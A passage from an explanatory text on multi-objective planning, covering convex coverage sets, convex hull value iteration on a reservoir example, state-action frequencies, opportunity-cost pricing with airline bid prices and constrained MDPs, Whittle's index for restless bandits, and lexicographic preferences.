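No single place dominates place 4, so it belongs to the Pareto set if the animal must pick one place. But it is never best under a weighted sum, so it is not in the convex coverage set. An animal that goes to place 1 a quarter of the time and to place 3 the rest of the time averages 0.7 hay and 0.45 carrot, which is better than place 4.

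Roijers and colleagues explain that, in general, mixtures of neighbouring policies in the convex coverage set can reach every point of the Pareto set. If randomising is acceptable, the planner can therefore store a finite list of policies and construct the rest on request. The table shows which set a planner needs when the utility function is unknown but applies to average totals.

| Form of the utility function | Randomising acceptable | Randomising unacceptable |
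|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Convex coverage set | Convex coverage set |
| Any function that never falls when an attribute rises | Convex coverage set and its mixtures | Pareto set |

A planner needs the Pareto set in only one of these four cases, although many researchers take it as their goal. That case is also awkward because the best policies may have to change over time. D. J. White gave an example in 1982 with one state and three actions, which yield rewards of (3,0), (0,3) and (1,1) per step. With a discount factor of 0.5, always taking the third action gives discounted totals of (2,2). Alternating between the first two gives (4,2), which dominates it. If utility is the product of the two totals, alternating scores 8 and the third action scores 4. Tossing a fair coin once to choose the first or second action, then taking that action forever, gives average totals of (3,3), which score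 9.

### Convex hull value iteration

Barrett and Narayanan's algorithm, *convex hull value iteration*, finds a convex coverage set in one run. For each state, it stores a set of vectors, one for each policy that is best under some weights, whereas ordinary value iteration stores only the best value found so far.

A small reservoir problem shows the steps. In winter, the operator either releases water to generate power or stores it. In spring, the reservoir is then either full or low, and the operator uses the water for turbines or irrigation. Rewards are undiscounted and written as (power, irrigation).

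| State | Action | Reward | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | Release | (3,0) | Full or low, with equal probability |
| Winter | Store | (0,0) | Full |
| Full | Turbines | (8,0) | End |
| Full | Irrigate | (0,8) | End |
| Low | Turbines | (4,0) | End |
| Low | Irrigate | (0,6) | End |

Let $V(s)$ be the set of vectors for state $s$ and $Q(s,a)$ the set for taking action $a$ there. In the notation of Whiteson and Roijers, each pass computes

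$$Q(s,a)=\bigoplus_{s'}T(s,a,s')\left[\mathbf R(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\right],\qquad V(s)=\text{prune}\Big(\bigcup_a Q(s,a)\Big).$$

The symbol $\bigoplus$ means adding every vector in one set to every vector in the other, because the planner can choose separately what to do in each possible next state. Pruning removes every vector that is not needed for any choice of weights.

All the sets start as {(0,0)}. The first pass gives {(8,0), (0,8)} for a full reservoir and {(4,0), (0,6)} for a low one. Neither set needs pruning.

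On the second pass, releasing water in winter leads to each spring state half the time. Halving the spring vectors gives {(4,0), (0,4)} and {(2,0), (0,3)}. There are four ways to add one vector from each set, and the winter reward of (3,0) is added to each sum. Storing water always leads to a full reservoir, so it contributes (8,0) and (0,8).

| Winter | If full | If low | Average totals | Best when the weight on power is |
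|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Turbines | Turbines | (9,0) | above 0.6 |
| Release | Turbines | Irrigate | (7,3) | from 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Release | Irrigate | Turbines | (5,4) | never |
| Release | Irrigate | Irrigate | (3,7) | from 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Store | Turbines | – | (8,0) | never |
| Store | Irrigate | – | (0,8) | below 0.25 |

The planner removes (8,0) because (9,0) dominates it. No vector dominates (5,4), so the planner checks whether any weighting would make it a best choice. Let $w$ be the weight on power and $1-w$ the weight on irrigation. The vector (5,4) scores at least as well as (7,3) only if $w$ is at most 1/3, and at least as well as (3,7) only if $w$ is at least 0.6. No weight satisfies both conditions, so the planner removes (5,4) too. With more attributes, the planner makes this check by solving a small linear programme, which maximises a weighted sum subject to linear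 limits.

The four remaining vectors form the convex coverage set, and a third pass changes nothing. In a problem that never ends, the planner repeats the passes with discounting until the sets converge.

The method works because, for any fixed weights, adding the highest-scoring vector from each set gives the highest-scoring sum. Picking that vector from every set therefore reproduces ordinary value iteration for those weights. With equal weights, for example, the spring states are worth 4 and 3, so releasing water is worth 1.5 + 2 + 1.5 = 5. Both (7,3) and (3,7) also score 5.

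The weight ranges show why guessing weights is frustrating. Raising the weight on power from 0.3 to 0.45 changes nothing, but raising it from 0.45 to 0.55 increases the average power from 3 to 7.

Barrett and Narayanan point out that the ranges can also reveal someone's preferences. If an operator who maximises a weighted sum releases water in winter and then irrigates from a full reservoir, the weight on power must lie between 0.25 and 0.5.

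### State-action frequencies

Average totals also have a simpler description. The *state-action frequency* $x(s,a)$ is the expected number of times that a policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted if rewards are. To find the average total of attribute $i$, multiply each frequency by the reward for that state and action, then add up the results:

$$J_i=\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,r_i(s,a).$$

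The rewards are fixed numbers, so each average total is a linear function of the frequencies. This is true even when attributes interact strongly in the user's utility function, because the calculation has not yet used that function.

The frequencies must be consistent with the process. Perny, Weng and colleagues (2013), in *Approximation of Lorenz-Optimal Solutions in Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes*, state the conditions as

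$$\sum_a x(s,a)=\mu(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}x(s',a')\,T(s',a',s),\qquad x(s,a)\ge 0,$$

where $\mu(s)$ is the probability of starting in state $s$. In words, the number of times the process leaves a state must equal the number of times it starts there or arrives there. In the reservoir problem, the two winter frequencies add up to 1. The two for a low reservoir add up to half the frequency of releasing water in winter.

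Any frequencies that meet these conditions correspond to a policy. Its probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$ is $x(s,a)$ divided by the sum of the frequencies for all actions in $s$. Suppose the operator always releases water in winter, always irrigates from a low reservoir, and tosses a coin when the reservoir is full. The frequencies are 1 for releasing in winter, 1/4 for each action when full, and 1/2 for irrigating when low. Average power is $3+8\times\tfrac14=5$, and average irrigation is $8\times\tfrac14+6\times\tfrac12=5$.

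All the conditions are linear, so the possible frequencies form a *polytope*, a shape with flat sides, whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. The achievable average totals also form a polytope. A weighted sum always reaches its maximum at a corner, so a planner with known weights never needs to randomise.

### Maximising the utility of the average

With average-outcome utility, the planner looks for the frequencies that maximise

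$$f\Big(\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,\mathbf r(s,a)\Big),$$

where $f$ is the utility function. If $f$ is concave, this is a convex optimisation problem, like AETDICE's.

Suppose the reservoir operator's utility is $\log J_1+\log J_2$, which ranks average totals by their product. The best deterministic policies that ignore past years average (7,3) and (3,7), each with a product of 21. The coin-tossing policy averages (5,5), halfway along the edge between them, with a product of 25. A curved utility function is often highest in the middle of an edge because the first units of a scarce attribute are worth more than the last units of a plentiful one.

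Solving the Bellman equation cannot produce this policy, because the best choice at one reservoir level in spring depends on what the operator would have done at the other level, although the two never occur in the same year. An operator who irrigates when the reservoir is low does best to toss a coin when it is full, while one who runs the turbines when it is low does best always to irrigate when it is full.

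Since no single reward can represent average-outcome utility, Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, rewrite the problem as a game between two players. For a logarithm, the idea rests on the identity

$$\log J=\min_{w>0}\,(wJ-\log w-1).$$

One player chooses weights to make the score as low as possible, and the other chooses the best policy for those weights, which is an ordinary planning problem. In the reservoir problem, the weights settle at 0.2 each. At these weights (7,3) and (3,7) tie, so the weights do not identify the right policy. The planner can find that policy by averaging the frequencies over many rounds of the game.

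Learning from experience creates another difficulty, which *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ganesh and Aggarwal, 2026) addresses for programs that improve a policy in small steps. To weigh the attributes, such a program needs the slope of $f$ at the true average totals, but it has only estimates of those totals. Even when the estimates are right on average, the slopes computed from them can be biased. Suppose true average irrigation is 5 and the estimate is equally likely to be 4 or 6. The slope of the logarithm at 5 is 0.2, but the slopes at 4 and 6 are 1/4 and 1/6, which average about 0.208. Large batches reduce this error but take a lot of data. The paper's method uses mostly small batches and occasionally large ones, and combines them so that the result has about as little bias as a large batch. The data needed for greater accuracy then grows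 at the same rate as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

### A menu too large to read

A council can compare four reservoir policies, but larger problems may have far too many policies to compare, because the number of Pareto-optimal vectors can grow exponentially with the number of states. Hayes and colleagues agree that the full Pareto set is usually too large, and recommend using whatever is already known about the user's utility to shorten the list.

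Perny and colleagues describe a way to shorten the list of trade-offs without knowing anything about the user. The planner can set a tolerance, such as 10 per cent, and drop any vector that is no more than 10 per cent better in any attribute than one kept on the list. A list that includes (7,3) could then omit (7.5,3.2).

They also propose using fairness when the attributes are different people's shares. Moving a little from someone with more to someone with less should improve the result, as long as it leaves a smaller gap between them. By this rule (10,10) is better than (14,6). (11,11) is also better than (12,9), because a transfer of one unit turns (12,9) into (11,10), and adding one unit to that gives (11,11). In one family of problems, the rule reduces an exponentially long list of vectors to two. But it makes sense only if the attributes share a common unit, so it does not apply to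 attributes such as electricity and irrigation.

Another option is to ask the user to compare pairs of plans. Hayes and colleagues cite a system by Luisa Zintgraf and others that estimates a utility function from the answers. This still requires interviewing the user, which computing the trade-offs first was supposed to avoid, but the questions are now about actual plans.

*Solution Methods for Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Mifrani, 2026), a software package, includes a function that picks the vector closest to an ideal point, which has the best value of every attribute. This mechanical rule still depends on a choice of weights, because the units of measurement determine them. For the reservoir, the ideal is (9,8) and the closest of the four vectors is (7,3). If the operator measures power in units twice as large, the power figures halve and (3,7) becomes the closest.

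### An average that nobody experiences

The coin-tossing policy averages 5 units of irrigation a year, but farmers receive 6 units in half of years, 8 in a quarter and nothing in the remaining quarter. The average is of little use to a farmer who would go bankrupt after one dry year.

Roijers and colleagues accept that choosing a patient's treatment by coin toss may be inappropriate, and Hayes and colleagues reject any policy with a chance of opening the dam gates and flooding a town. In such cases they would forbid randomising or apply utility to whole outcomes. A reservoir operator could also run the turbines every second time the reservoir is full in spring, which gives the same long-run average as randomising.

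Forbidding randomisation does not remove the objection. The deterministic policy that averages (7,3) leaves the farmers with no water in half of all years, because it runs the turbines whenever the reservoir is full. A better response is to add the chance of a dry year to the menu as a third attribute. The planner can count −1 whenever the operator runs the turbines in spring, so this chance is also a linear function of the frequencies. The chance is 50 per cent for the policy that averages (7,3), 25 per cent for the coin-tossing policy, and zero for the one that averages (3,7). This method works only if someone thinks of the attribute first. For the general case of users who care about whole outcomes, Hayes and colleagues noted in 2021 that nobody had yet defined a suitable coverage set.

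### Recent methods

Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) prove in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* that neighbouring corners of the Pareto set almost always differ in the action for just one state, so planners no longer need to handle a set of vectors in every state. The reservoir problem has this pattern. Starting from (9,0), changing the action for a low reservoir gives (7,3), then changing the action for a full one gives (3,7), and then changing the winter action gives (0,8).

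The algorithm solves one ordinary MDP to find a first corner of the Pareto set. It then evaluates every policy that differs from this one in a single state, discards the dominated ones, identifies which edges and faces belong to the Pareto set, and moves on to the next corners. This finds the whole set, including mixtures of policies, without searching through possible weights. The method requires known transition probabilities and a positive chance of starting in every state.

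For larger problems, researchers often train a neural network that takes the user's preferences as input. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) uses one such network to cover the whole Pareto set. *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reduces the number of objectives to make learning manageable.

Researchers often judge these programs by *hypervolume*, which for two attributes is the area of all points that the program's policies dominate, down to some reference point. This measure can mislead when randomising is acceptable. With (0,0) as the reference point, the four useful reservoir policies have a hypervolume of 33. Adding (5,4) raises it to 35, even though an operator who can randomise has no use for that policy. Removing (9,0) or (0,8) would not lower the hypervolume, although each is the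 best policy for some weights.

State-action frequencies are also used outside planning with known probabilities. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses them for learning under limits on several costs, and *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Tote Allocation in Human-Robot Collaborative Fulfillment Centers* (2026) uses them with mixtures of policies to allocate containers in warehouses. In software verification, *Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking for Real-Time Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2026) gives an algorithm for optimising a convex function over the polytope of achievable totals. *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models* (2026) proves that a planner can use one set of sampled transitions to find a nearly optimal policy for every choice of weights, so a user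 who changes the weights does not have to collect new data.

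## The view that each action should be charged for what it gives up

Instead of choosing from a menu of policies, a reservoir operator could put a price on water. The planner would keep a single reward, such as the value of the power sold, and subtract what the water could have earned in its best other use. Economists and operations researchers have built several planning methods on this idea. It is hard to find the right price and to know when the planner has already taken it into account.

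### Opportunity costs inside the Bellman equation

Let $Q(s,a)$ be the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. The Bellman equation sets $V^{*}(s)$ equal to the largest $Q(s,a)$ over all actions $a$.

Suppose one action has a value of 7 and the only other has a value of 5. Choosing the second means giving up the first, for a loss of 2. In general, the opportunity cost of an action is $V^{*}(s)-Q(s,a)$, which is zero for the best action and positive for any worse one. A planner that picks the highest $Q$ therefore already compares each action with the best alternative in the model. Subtracting the opportunity cost from the reward would add nothing, since computing it requires $V^{*}$.

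The same equation gives the *shadow price* of a scarce resource, which is the opportunity cost of using one unit. If the state includes the number of units left, $x$, the shadow price is $V^{*}(x)-V^{*}(x-1)$, the difference between the highest value the planner can expect with that unit and without it.

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, defines opportunity cost without fixing a reward function. It exists at a state if two of the possible next states have different best values under at least one reward function. Turner proves that a deterministic process with discounting contains opportunity costs exactly when some state offers more than one possible future. A planner also needs to know the size of these costs, which depends on the reward function.

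### Time and computation outside the model

A Bellman equation cannot compare an action with an alternative that the modeller left out. A program that plans a single delivery, for example, will treat its own computing time as free unless someone adds a cost for it. Doyle (1994), in *A Reasoning Economy for Planning and Replanning*, objects that computation merely seems free once the machines are in place. In a large military operation, an hour of computing might save a flight if planners spend it on one part of the plan, but save lives if they spend it on another.

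Horvitz (1987), in *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints*, defines the net value of a computation as the increase it brings in the decision's expected utility, minus the cost of computing. That cost can have several attributes. For a physician who consults a diagnosis program, it includes the delay and any difficulty in following the program's explanation. A quick approximation can therefore be worth more than a complete analysis that arrives too late.

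*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) models the choice of what to compute as its own MDP. The state is the list of results so far. The program can run another simulation, which subtracts $c$ from its reward, or stop and take the option with the highest expected utility.

In a reduced version of one of their examples, a program has to choose between two moves. The first has a utility of 1.5 or −1.5, and the second 1.75 or 0.25, with equal probability in each case. Each simulation takes 0.2 off the final utility and reveals the utility of one move exactly. Without any simulation, the program takes the second move, which is worth 1 on average. If it simulates the first move, it can take that move when the result is good and the second move otherwise, for an average of 1.25. Subtracting 0.2 leaves 1.05, so the simulation has a net value of 0.05. Simulating only the second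 move has a net value of −0.2, because even its bad result, 0.25, is better than the first move's average of 0, so the program would make the same choice either way.

Hay and colleagues also prove that the expected number of simulations under the best policy is at most the value of perfect information divided by $c$. In this example, knowing both utilities in advance would be worth 0.3125, so the best policy runs at most about 1.6 simulations on average.

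Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald (1989) had earlier applied the idea to the board game Othello in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*. They report that their program soundly beat a standard search program that evaluated positions in the same way, while examining significantly fewer positions. The program judged each computation as if it were the last one before the move. Russell and Wefald show that this assumption does not hold in general, and Hay and colleagues add that it makes a program stop too early. The assumption has the same weakness as choosing interview questions one at a time, because two computations together may change a decision that neither could change alone.

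All of this takes $c$ as given. If a program has other things to do, the cost of a second of computing should depend on what those things are worth.

### Pricing time at the average reward rate

Suppose a worker can always choose between a job that pays 10 and takes 5 steps and one that pays 6 and takes 2. If the worker can do only one job and has no other use for the time, they should take the one that pays 10. But over ten steps, two long jobs pay a total of 20, while five short jobs pay 30.

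Let $\rho$ be the highest average reward per step that the worker can sustain, which here is 3. Every step spent on one job is unavailable for the others, so each job should be charged $\rho$ per step. The long job is then worth $10-5\times3=-5$ and the short one $6-2\times3=0$, so the short job is the right choice.

When jobs also change the state, the planner solves

$$h(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)-\rho\,\tau(s,a)+\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,h(s')\Big],$$

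where $\tau(s,a)$ is the expected duration of the action and $h(s)$ measures how much better or worse it is to start in $s$ than in some reference state. Both $h$ and $\rho$ are unknown at first. Uribe Muriel, Lozano and Anderson (2015), in *Optimal Nudging*, fix a value for $\rho$, solve the resulting problem as an ordinary one with total rewards, and then adjust $\rho$. Their rule for the adjustment keeps the remaining uncertainty about $\rho$ as small as possible, but a simpler rule is enough for the two jobs. At a price of 2, the short job is worth 2 and the long one nothing. The best job should be worth exactly zero, so 2 is too low. The short job's own rate is 3, and at that price the best job is worth zero.

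One of their examples is a game that pays \$1 for a win and costs \$1 for a loss. A cautious strategy always wins but takes 100 moves, while a fast one wins 60 per cent of the time and takes 10. The cautious player earns 1 cent per move and the fast player 2 cents. If each move costs 2 cents, a cautious game is worth $1-2=-\$1$ and a fast one $0.20-0.20=0$. For someone who will play only once and has nothing else to do with the time, moves are free, so the cautious strategy is better.

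The opportunity cost of time also depends on how often good opportunities arise. Suppose the worker can no longer choose freely between the jobs. After each job, the worker is offered the short or the long one with equal probability, and can decline it and wait one step for a new offer. Accepting every offer earns an average of 8 per job in 3.5 steps, or about 2.29 per step. Accepting only short jobs earns 6 per job in an average of 3 steps, including the wait, or 2 per step. With each step charged at 2.29, the long job is worth −1.43, but declining it uses a step and is worth −2.29. The worker should therefore accept the long job, even though doing so would be a mistake if short jobs were always available.

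Niv, Daw and colleagues (2006), in *Tonic dopamine*, use the same charge to explain how fast animals work. A rat that takes $\tau$ seconds to press a lever incurs an effort cost of $k/\tau$, because fast movements are tiring, and gives up $\rho\tau$ in other rewards. The sum of the two is smallest when

$$\tau=\sqrt{k/\rho}.$$

With this effort cost, the best time is inversely proportional to the square root of the average reward, so quadrupling the average reward halves the best time. (The paper describes the best time as inversely proportional to the average reward itself.) Food is worth more to a hungry rat, so the rat gives up more with every second it spends. The model therefore predicts that hungry rats will do everything faster, even grooming, which brings no food. This fits the common observation that hungry rats are jumpy. Niv and colleagues suggest that the background level of dopamine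 signals the average reward.

Opportunity cost is harder to estimate outside a laboratory. *Performance-gated deliberation* points out that people have alternatives at several levels, such as leaving a job or a whole career, and that the value of those alternatives changes over time.

### Bid prices for airline seats

An airline has one seat left on a flight. A customer offers \$100 now, and there is an even chance that someone will offer \$300 later. Let $V(n)$ be the expected future revenue with $n$ seats left. Then $V(1)=\$150$ and $V(0)=\$0$, so the opportunity cost of selling the seat now is $V(1)-V(0)=\$150$. The airline should refuse \$100 but should accept \$200.

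The charge for selling a seat depends on how many are left. Suppose two people might each offer an airline \$300 later, independently and with probability one half. The last seat is worth \$225, because the chance of at least one offer is three quarters. Two seats are worth \$300 together, so the second adds \$75. The airline should accept \$100 now if it has two seats left and refuse it if it has one.

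A planner that tracks the seats already accounts for this cost. If it also subtracted \$150 from a \$200 offer for the last seat, it would compare \$50 with the \$150 it expects from waiting and wrongly refuse. The airline should subtract the \$150 only when it judges the sale without considering what the seat might earn later.

Talluri and van Ryzin (1998), in *An Analysis of Bid-Price Controls for Network Revenue Management*, apply this reasoning to a whole network of flights. Let $J(x)$ be the highest expected revenue from future sales when the list $x$ gives the seats left on each flight. If a trip uses the seats in the list $a$, the airline should accept a fare $r$ when there is room and

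$$r\ge J(x)-J(x-a).$$

But $J$ usually has too many values to compute. With 20 flights of 100 seats, there are about $10^{40}$ combinations of remaining seats. A *bid-price control* sets one price $\mu_i$ for each flight and accepts a booking if the fare is at least the sum of the prices for the flights on the trip. The airline then needs only 20 numbers at a time, which takes far less computation, but separate prices cannot always reproduce the best decisions about connecting trips.

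To find the prices, Talluri and van Ryzin let the airline oversell, at a cost of $\mu_i$ for each extra seat on flight $i$, and credit it with $\mu_i$ for each seat left empty. The airline should then accept every fare that covers the bid prices of its flights, so it can consider each request separately. Its expected revenue in this relaxed problem is never below the true optimum, and the best prices minimize the excess. At those prices, expected sales equal capacity on every flight with a positive price.

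For the single seat with one possible later offer, the relaxed revenue at price $\mu$ is

$$\max(100-\mu,0)+\tfrac12\max(300-\mu,0)+\mu .$$

This is smallest at $\mu=100$, where it equals 200. The airline in the relaxed problem can earn \$200 on average by taking the \$100 offer half the time and the \$300 offer whenever it comes, which sells one seat on average. But this policy sometimes sells two seats, which an airline with one seat cannot do. The true optimum is an expected \$150, which is also the seat's true opportunity cost.

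The gap matters less on a larger scale, because random variations in demand partly cancel. Talluri and van Ryzin prove that if capacity and demand grow together by a factor of $\theta$, fixed bid prices lose at most a share of revenue proportional to $1/\sqrt\theta$. (They assume that fares vary continuously, which rules out ties such as the one at \$100.)

They also warn that a bid price is not always an opportunity cost. If the airline's forecast includes only the possible \$300 offer, expected sales are half a seat and the method sets the price at zero. The airline would then correctly accept the \$300 offer, but it would also accept an unexpected \$100 offer, although the seat is worth \$150. Airlines often face this problem with group bookings, which forecasts typically leave out.

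Bid prices can also change over time. *On Bid-price Controls for Network Revenue Management* proves that the optimal shadow price of capacity is a martingale, meaning its expected future value always equals its present value. For example, the last seat is worth \$150 today, and later it will be worth \$300 if the customer arrives and nothing otherwise, which averages \$150.

### Constrained MDPs and their multipliers

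The airline's relaxed problem limits sales only on average. Many planning problems have such limits from the start and are called constrained MDPs. Eitan Altman's 1999 textbook is a standard reference on them.

Suppose a law requires the reservoir to supply at least 5 units of irrigation a year on average, and the operator wants as much power as possible. Write $J_1$ for a policy's average power and $J_2$ for its average irrigation. The *Lagrangian* adds the requirement to the objective at a price $\lambda$, called the *multiplier*:

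$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_1(\pi)+\lambda\,\big(J_2(\pi)-5\big).$$

For any fixed $\lambda$, finding the best policy means solving an ordinary MDP in which each unit of irrigation earns a reward of $\lambda$. The policies worth considering have average power and irrigation of (9,0), (7,3), (3,7) and (0,8).

The planner can find the price by trial and error. After each round, it raises the price in proportion to any shortfall or lowers it in proportion to any surplus, but never below zero:

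$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(5-J_2)\big).$$

With a step size $\eta$ of 0.15, the first four rounds are as follows.

| Round | Price of irrigation | Best policy | Shortfall | Next price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | (9,0) | 5 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.75 | (7,3) | 2 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 1.05 | (3,7) | −2 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.75 | (7,3) | 2 | 1.05 |

From then on the price alternates between 0.75 and 1.05. The two policies average (5,5), which is the best result that meets the requirement. With smaller and smaller steps, the price would settle at 1. At that price the two policies tie, so the planner still has to mix them in the right proportions, as in Szepesvári's example.

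The price of 1 is also a shadow price. If the law required 6 units of irrigation instead of 5, the best achievable power would fall from 5 to 4. The shadow price would be 2/3 if the requirement were below 3 units, and 3 if it were between 7 and 8. These are the exchange rates at which the operator would switch between neighbouring policies on the menu. The method uses the same trade-offs, but the legal requirement determines the rate, so nobody has to state one.

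Every nonnegative Lagrange multiplier gives an upper limit on what the operator can achieve. At 0.75, the highest value of the Lagrangian is $7+0.75\times(3-5)=5.5$, so no policy that meets the requirement can average more than 5.5 units of power. At 1, the limit falls to 5, which is the optimum. The lowest limit always equals the optimum when the operator can randomise, because average totals are linear functions of the state-action frequencies.

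### Whittle's index

Sometimes the scarce resource is attention. For example, a mechanic can service only one machine a day while the others continue to wear out. Peter Whittle called such problems *restless bandits* in the 1980s. "Bandit" is an old name for a slot machine, and a restless one changes even when nobody plays it. *Markovian restless bandits and index policies* (Niño-Mora, 2023) reviews the large literature that followed.

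The full problem has $N$ projects, of which exactly $M$ can be active at each step. Whittle relaxed this so that $M$ projects have to be active only on average, and attached a multiplier to the new limit. The multiplier works as a subsidy for leaving a project alone, and each project then becomes a small MDP of its own:

$$\text{maximise}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[r_n+\lambda\,(1-A_n)\big],$$

where $r_n$ is the project's reward and $A_n$ is 1 when it is active and 0 when it rests. The *Whittle index* of a state is the subsidy at which acting and waiting are equally good. Whittle proposed working on the $M$ projects with the highest indices at each step. One can also read the index as the most that a project in that state should pay for service.

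Consider a machine that earns 10 on its first day after a service, 2 on the second, when it is worn, and nothing after that, because it has broken down. A service takes a day, during which the machine earns nothing, and makes it new again. The machine receives the subsidy $\lambda$ on every day without a service.

| Schedule | Average earnings per day |
|---|---|
| Service whenever worn | $(10+\lambda)/2$ |
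| Service only when broken | $(12+2\lambda)/3$ |
| Never service | $\lambda$ |

The first two schedules are equally good at $\lambda=6$, so a worn machine has an index of 6. The last two are equally good at $\lambda=12$, so a broken machine has an index of 12. A new machine has an index of −10, because servicing it would lose a day's earnings of 10.

A second type of machine earns 8 when new and 7 when worn. The same calculation gives indices of −8 when new, −6 when worn and 15 when broken. If one machine of each type is broken, the mechanic should go to the second type, although it earns less on its first day, because it will earn for longer. When a machine of this type is worn, its index is negative, so an idle mechanic should leave it running.

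The index makes sense only if a project is *indexable*, meaning that as the subsidy rises, the set of states in which resting is best grows steadily from no states to all of them. Some projects fail this condition because a higher payment for resting can cause more work. For example, a machine might run untouched for two days if the mechanic services it today, but earn 1 today and then need servicing for two days in a row if the mechanic leaves it alone. With a subsidy of $\lambda$ per day of rest, servicing today earns an average of $2\lambda/3$ per day, and waiting earns $(1+\lambda)/3$. Waiting is therefore better with no subsidy, but servicing today is better with a subsidy of 2 because it allows more days of rest later.

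Whittle knew of no simple test for indexability. According to Niño-Mora, researchers usually guess that the best policy has a threshold, such as "service the machine once it reaches a certain age", and then show that the threshold moves in one direction as the subsidy changes. Many only assume that a threshold policy is best, because a proof is hard to find. *Conditions for indexability of restless bandits* (2020) gives conditions for indexability and an algorithm whose running time grows with the cube of the number of states.

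Formulas for the index are also hard to obtain, as *Whittle Index Policy for Three State Collapsing Bandits* (2026) notes. The mechanic's problem is easier because a service always returns the machine to the same condition. *Restless Multi-Process Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications to Self-Driving Microscopies* (2025) uses a similar reset to derive a formula for automated microscopes.

If projects stay frozen while nobody works on them, and only one can be active at a time, always choosing the project with the highest index is optimal for discounted rewards. John Gittins and D. M. Jones proved this before Whittle's work, and Whittle's index reduces to theirs in that case. For restless projects, the index rule is generally only an approximation, but it is useful because exact planning is so hard. Whittle conjectured that the rule would come close to the optimum as the numbers of projects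 and workers grew in proportion. Weber and Weiss (1990), in *On an index policy for restless bandits*, proved that the best possible reward per project approaches that of the relaxed problem. The relaxation therefore loses little when there are many projects, though this doesn't guarantee that the index rule does well.

### Solving the parts separately

Prices are attractive mainly because they divide a large problem into small ones. Twenty machines with three conditions each have about 3.5 billion joint states, while the indices for two types of machine fit in a table of six numbers. Each machine keeps a single reward and its own Bellman equation, and is linked to the other machines only through the price. Someone who accepts the reward hypothesis can therefore deal with scarcity without using reward vectors.

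In small cases the parts can even fit together exactly. Suppose the mechanic looks after two machines of each type. Write $g_n(\lambda)$ for the best average earnings of machine $n$, including the subsidy. For any subsidy of zero or more, no schedule can average more than

$$\sum_n g_n(\lambda)-\lambda\,(4-1),$$

because at least three machines rest on any day and the subsidies they receive are not real income. This limit is lowest at $\lambda=12$, where it equals $12+12+13+13-36=14$. If all four machines start out broken, the index rule soon settles into servicing the two machines of the second type and one of the first, each every third day. It leaves the fourth machine broken. The three working machines earn 5, 5 and 4 a day on average, for a total of 14, so no schedule can do better in the long run.

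Niño-Mora describes how other researchers extended the method to *weakly coupled* MDPs, in which only shared limits connect otherwise independent problems. With a price on each shared resource, the planner approximates the value of the whole system as a sum of functions, one for each part.

The parts of a problem can also be different goals for the same machine. Boutilier, Brafman and Geib (1997), in *Prioritized Goal Decomposition of Markov Decision Processes*, consider a workshop that earns 10 for pressing and drilling one part, 7 for painting it, and 2 for drilling a second part. Planning for the first part alone requires only 16 states. Their program plans for each part separately and then merges the plans, using $V^{*}(s)-Q(s,a)$ to find actions that suit one part and lose little value for the other. The parts still compete for the drill, because drilling a pressed part usually overheats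 the bit. When the plans conflict, the program gives priority to the more valuable part. A price on using the drill would be more flexible, since the second part could still use it whenever the first could wait with little loss.

Doyle proposes an artificial market to resolve such conflicts. Each task has a budget of resources and bids for help, and each computing procedure offers to turn resources into results. The system compares supply and demand at current prices, adjusts the prices, and repeats, much as the reservoir planner adjusts the price of irrigation. No participant needs to understand the whole plan. For example, a lorry carrying disinfectant to a hospital may matter more than one carrying the wounded if enough other tasks depend on the disinfectant. The disinfectant lorry will then have a higher price, even if nobody has programmed that judgement.

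Doyle's first version allocated time on only one processor. The procedure that won the bidding could run with no time limit, and handling tasks that had run out of budget took a lot of manual work. The theory also assumes that no single participant is large enough to move prices, which is often false in a market this small. Doyle had not yet seen this cause problems, but had tested the system only on a simple reasoning program.

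## The view that some goals are ranked and never traded

Prices work for airlines and reservoir operators because a large enough gain in one thing makes up for a loss in another. Some people deny that certain goals can be traded in this way. A transport authority may hold that no saving in journey time justifies a higher chance of a fatal crash, and still prefer the faster of two equally safe routes. Such preferences are *lexicographic*. The authority compares options on the most important attribute and uses the next one only to break ties, just as words in a dictionary are ordered by their second letter only when their first letters match.

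### No indifference curves and no single utility

Suppose safety and speed can each take any value from 0 to 1, and speed matters only when two options are equally safe. Then an option with safety 0.6 and speed 0.1 is better than one with safety 0.5 and speed 0.9. No two different options are equally good, because if they match in safety, they differ in speed, and the faster one is better. Each indifference curve is therefore a single point. There is also no marginal rate of substitution, since no gain in speed makes up for even the smallest loss of safety.

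Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no function can assign one real number to each point and preserve this order. Suppose some function $U$ did. At every safety level $x$, there would be an interval between $U(x,0)$ and the larger value $U(x,1)$. The intervals for different safety levels could not overlap, because the worst point at a higher level ranks above the best point at a lower one. Each interval would therefore contain a different fraction, so there would be at least as many fractions as real numbers between 0 and 1, which Georg Cantor had proved false.

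The proof requires the first attribute to be continuous. If safety had only ten whole-number levels and delays never reached 1,000 minutes, a score of 1,000 times the safety level minus the delay would rank every outcome correctly. But a probability can take any value from 0 to 1, so the proof applies when a planner compares chances of a crash.

### Hausner's ordered utilities

Also in 1954, Melvin Hausner worked out what remains of expected utility without the continuity axiom, which requires a break-even gamble between any better and worse outcome. Preferences that satisfy the other three axioms still have expected utilities, but there may be several of them in order of priority:

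$$A\succsim B\iff \big(u_1(A),\dots,u_K(A)\big)\ \ge_{\text{lex}}\ \big(u_1(B),\dots,u_K(B)\big).$$

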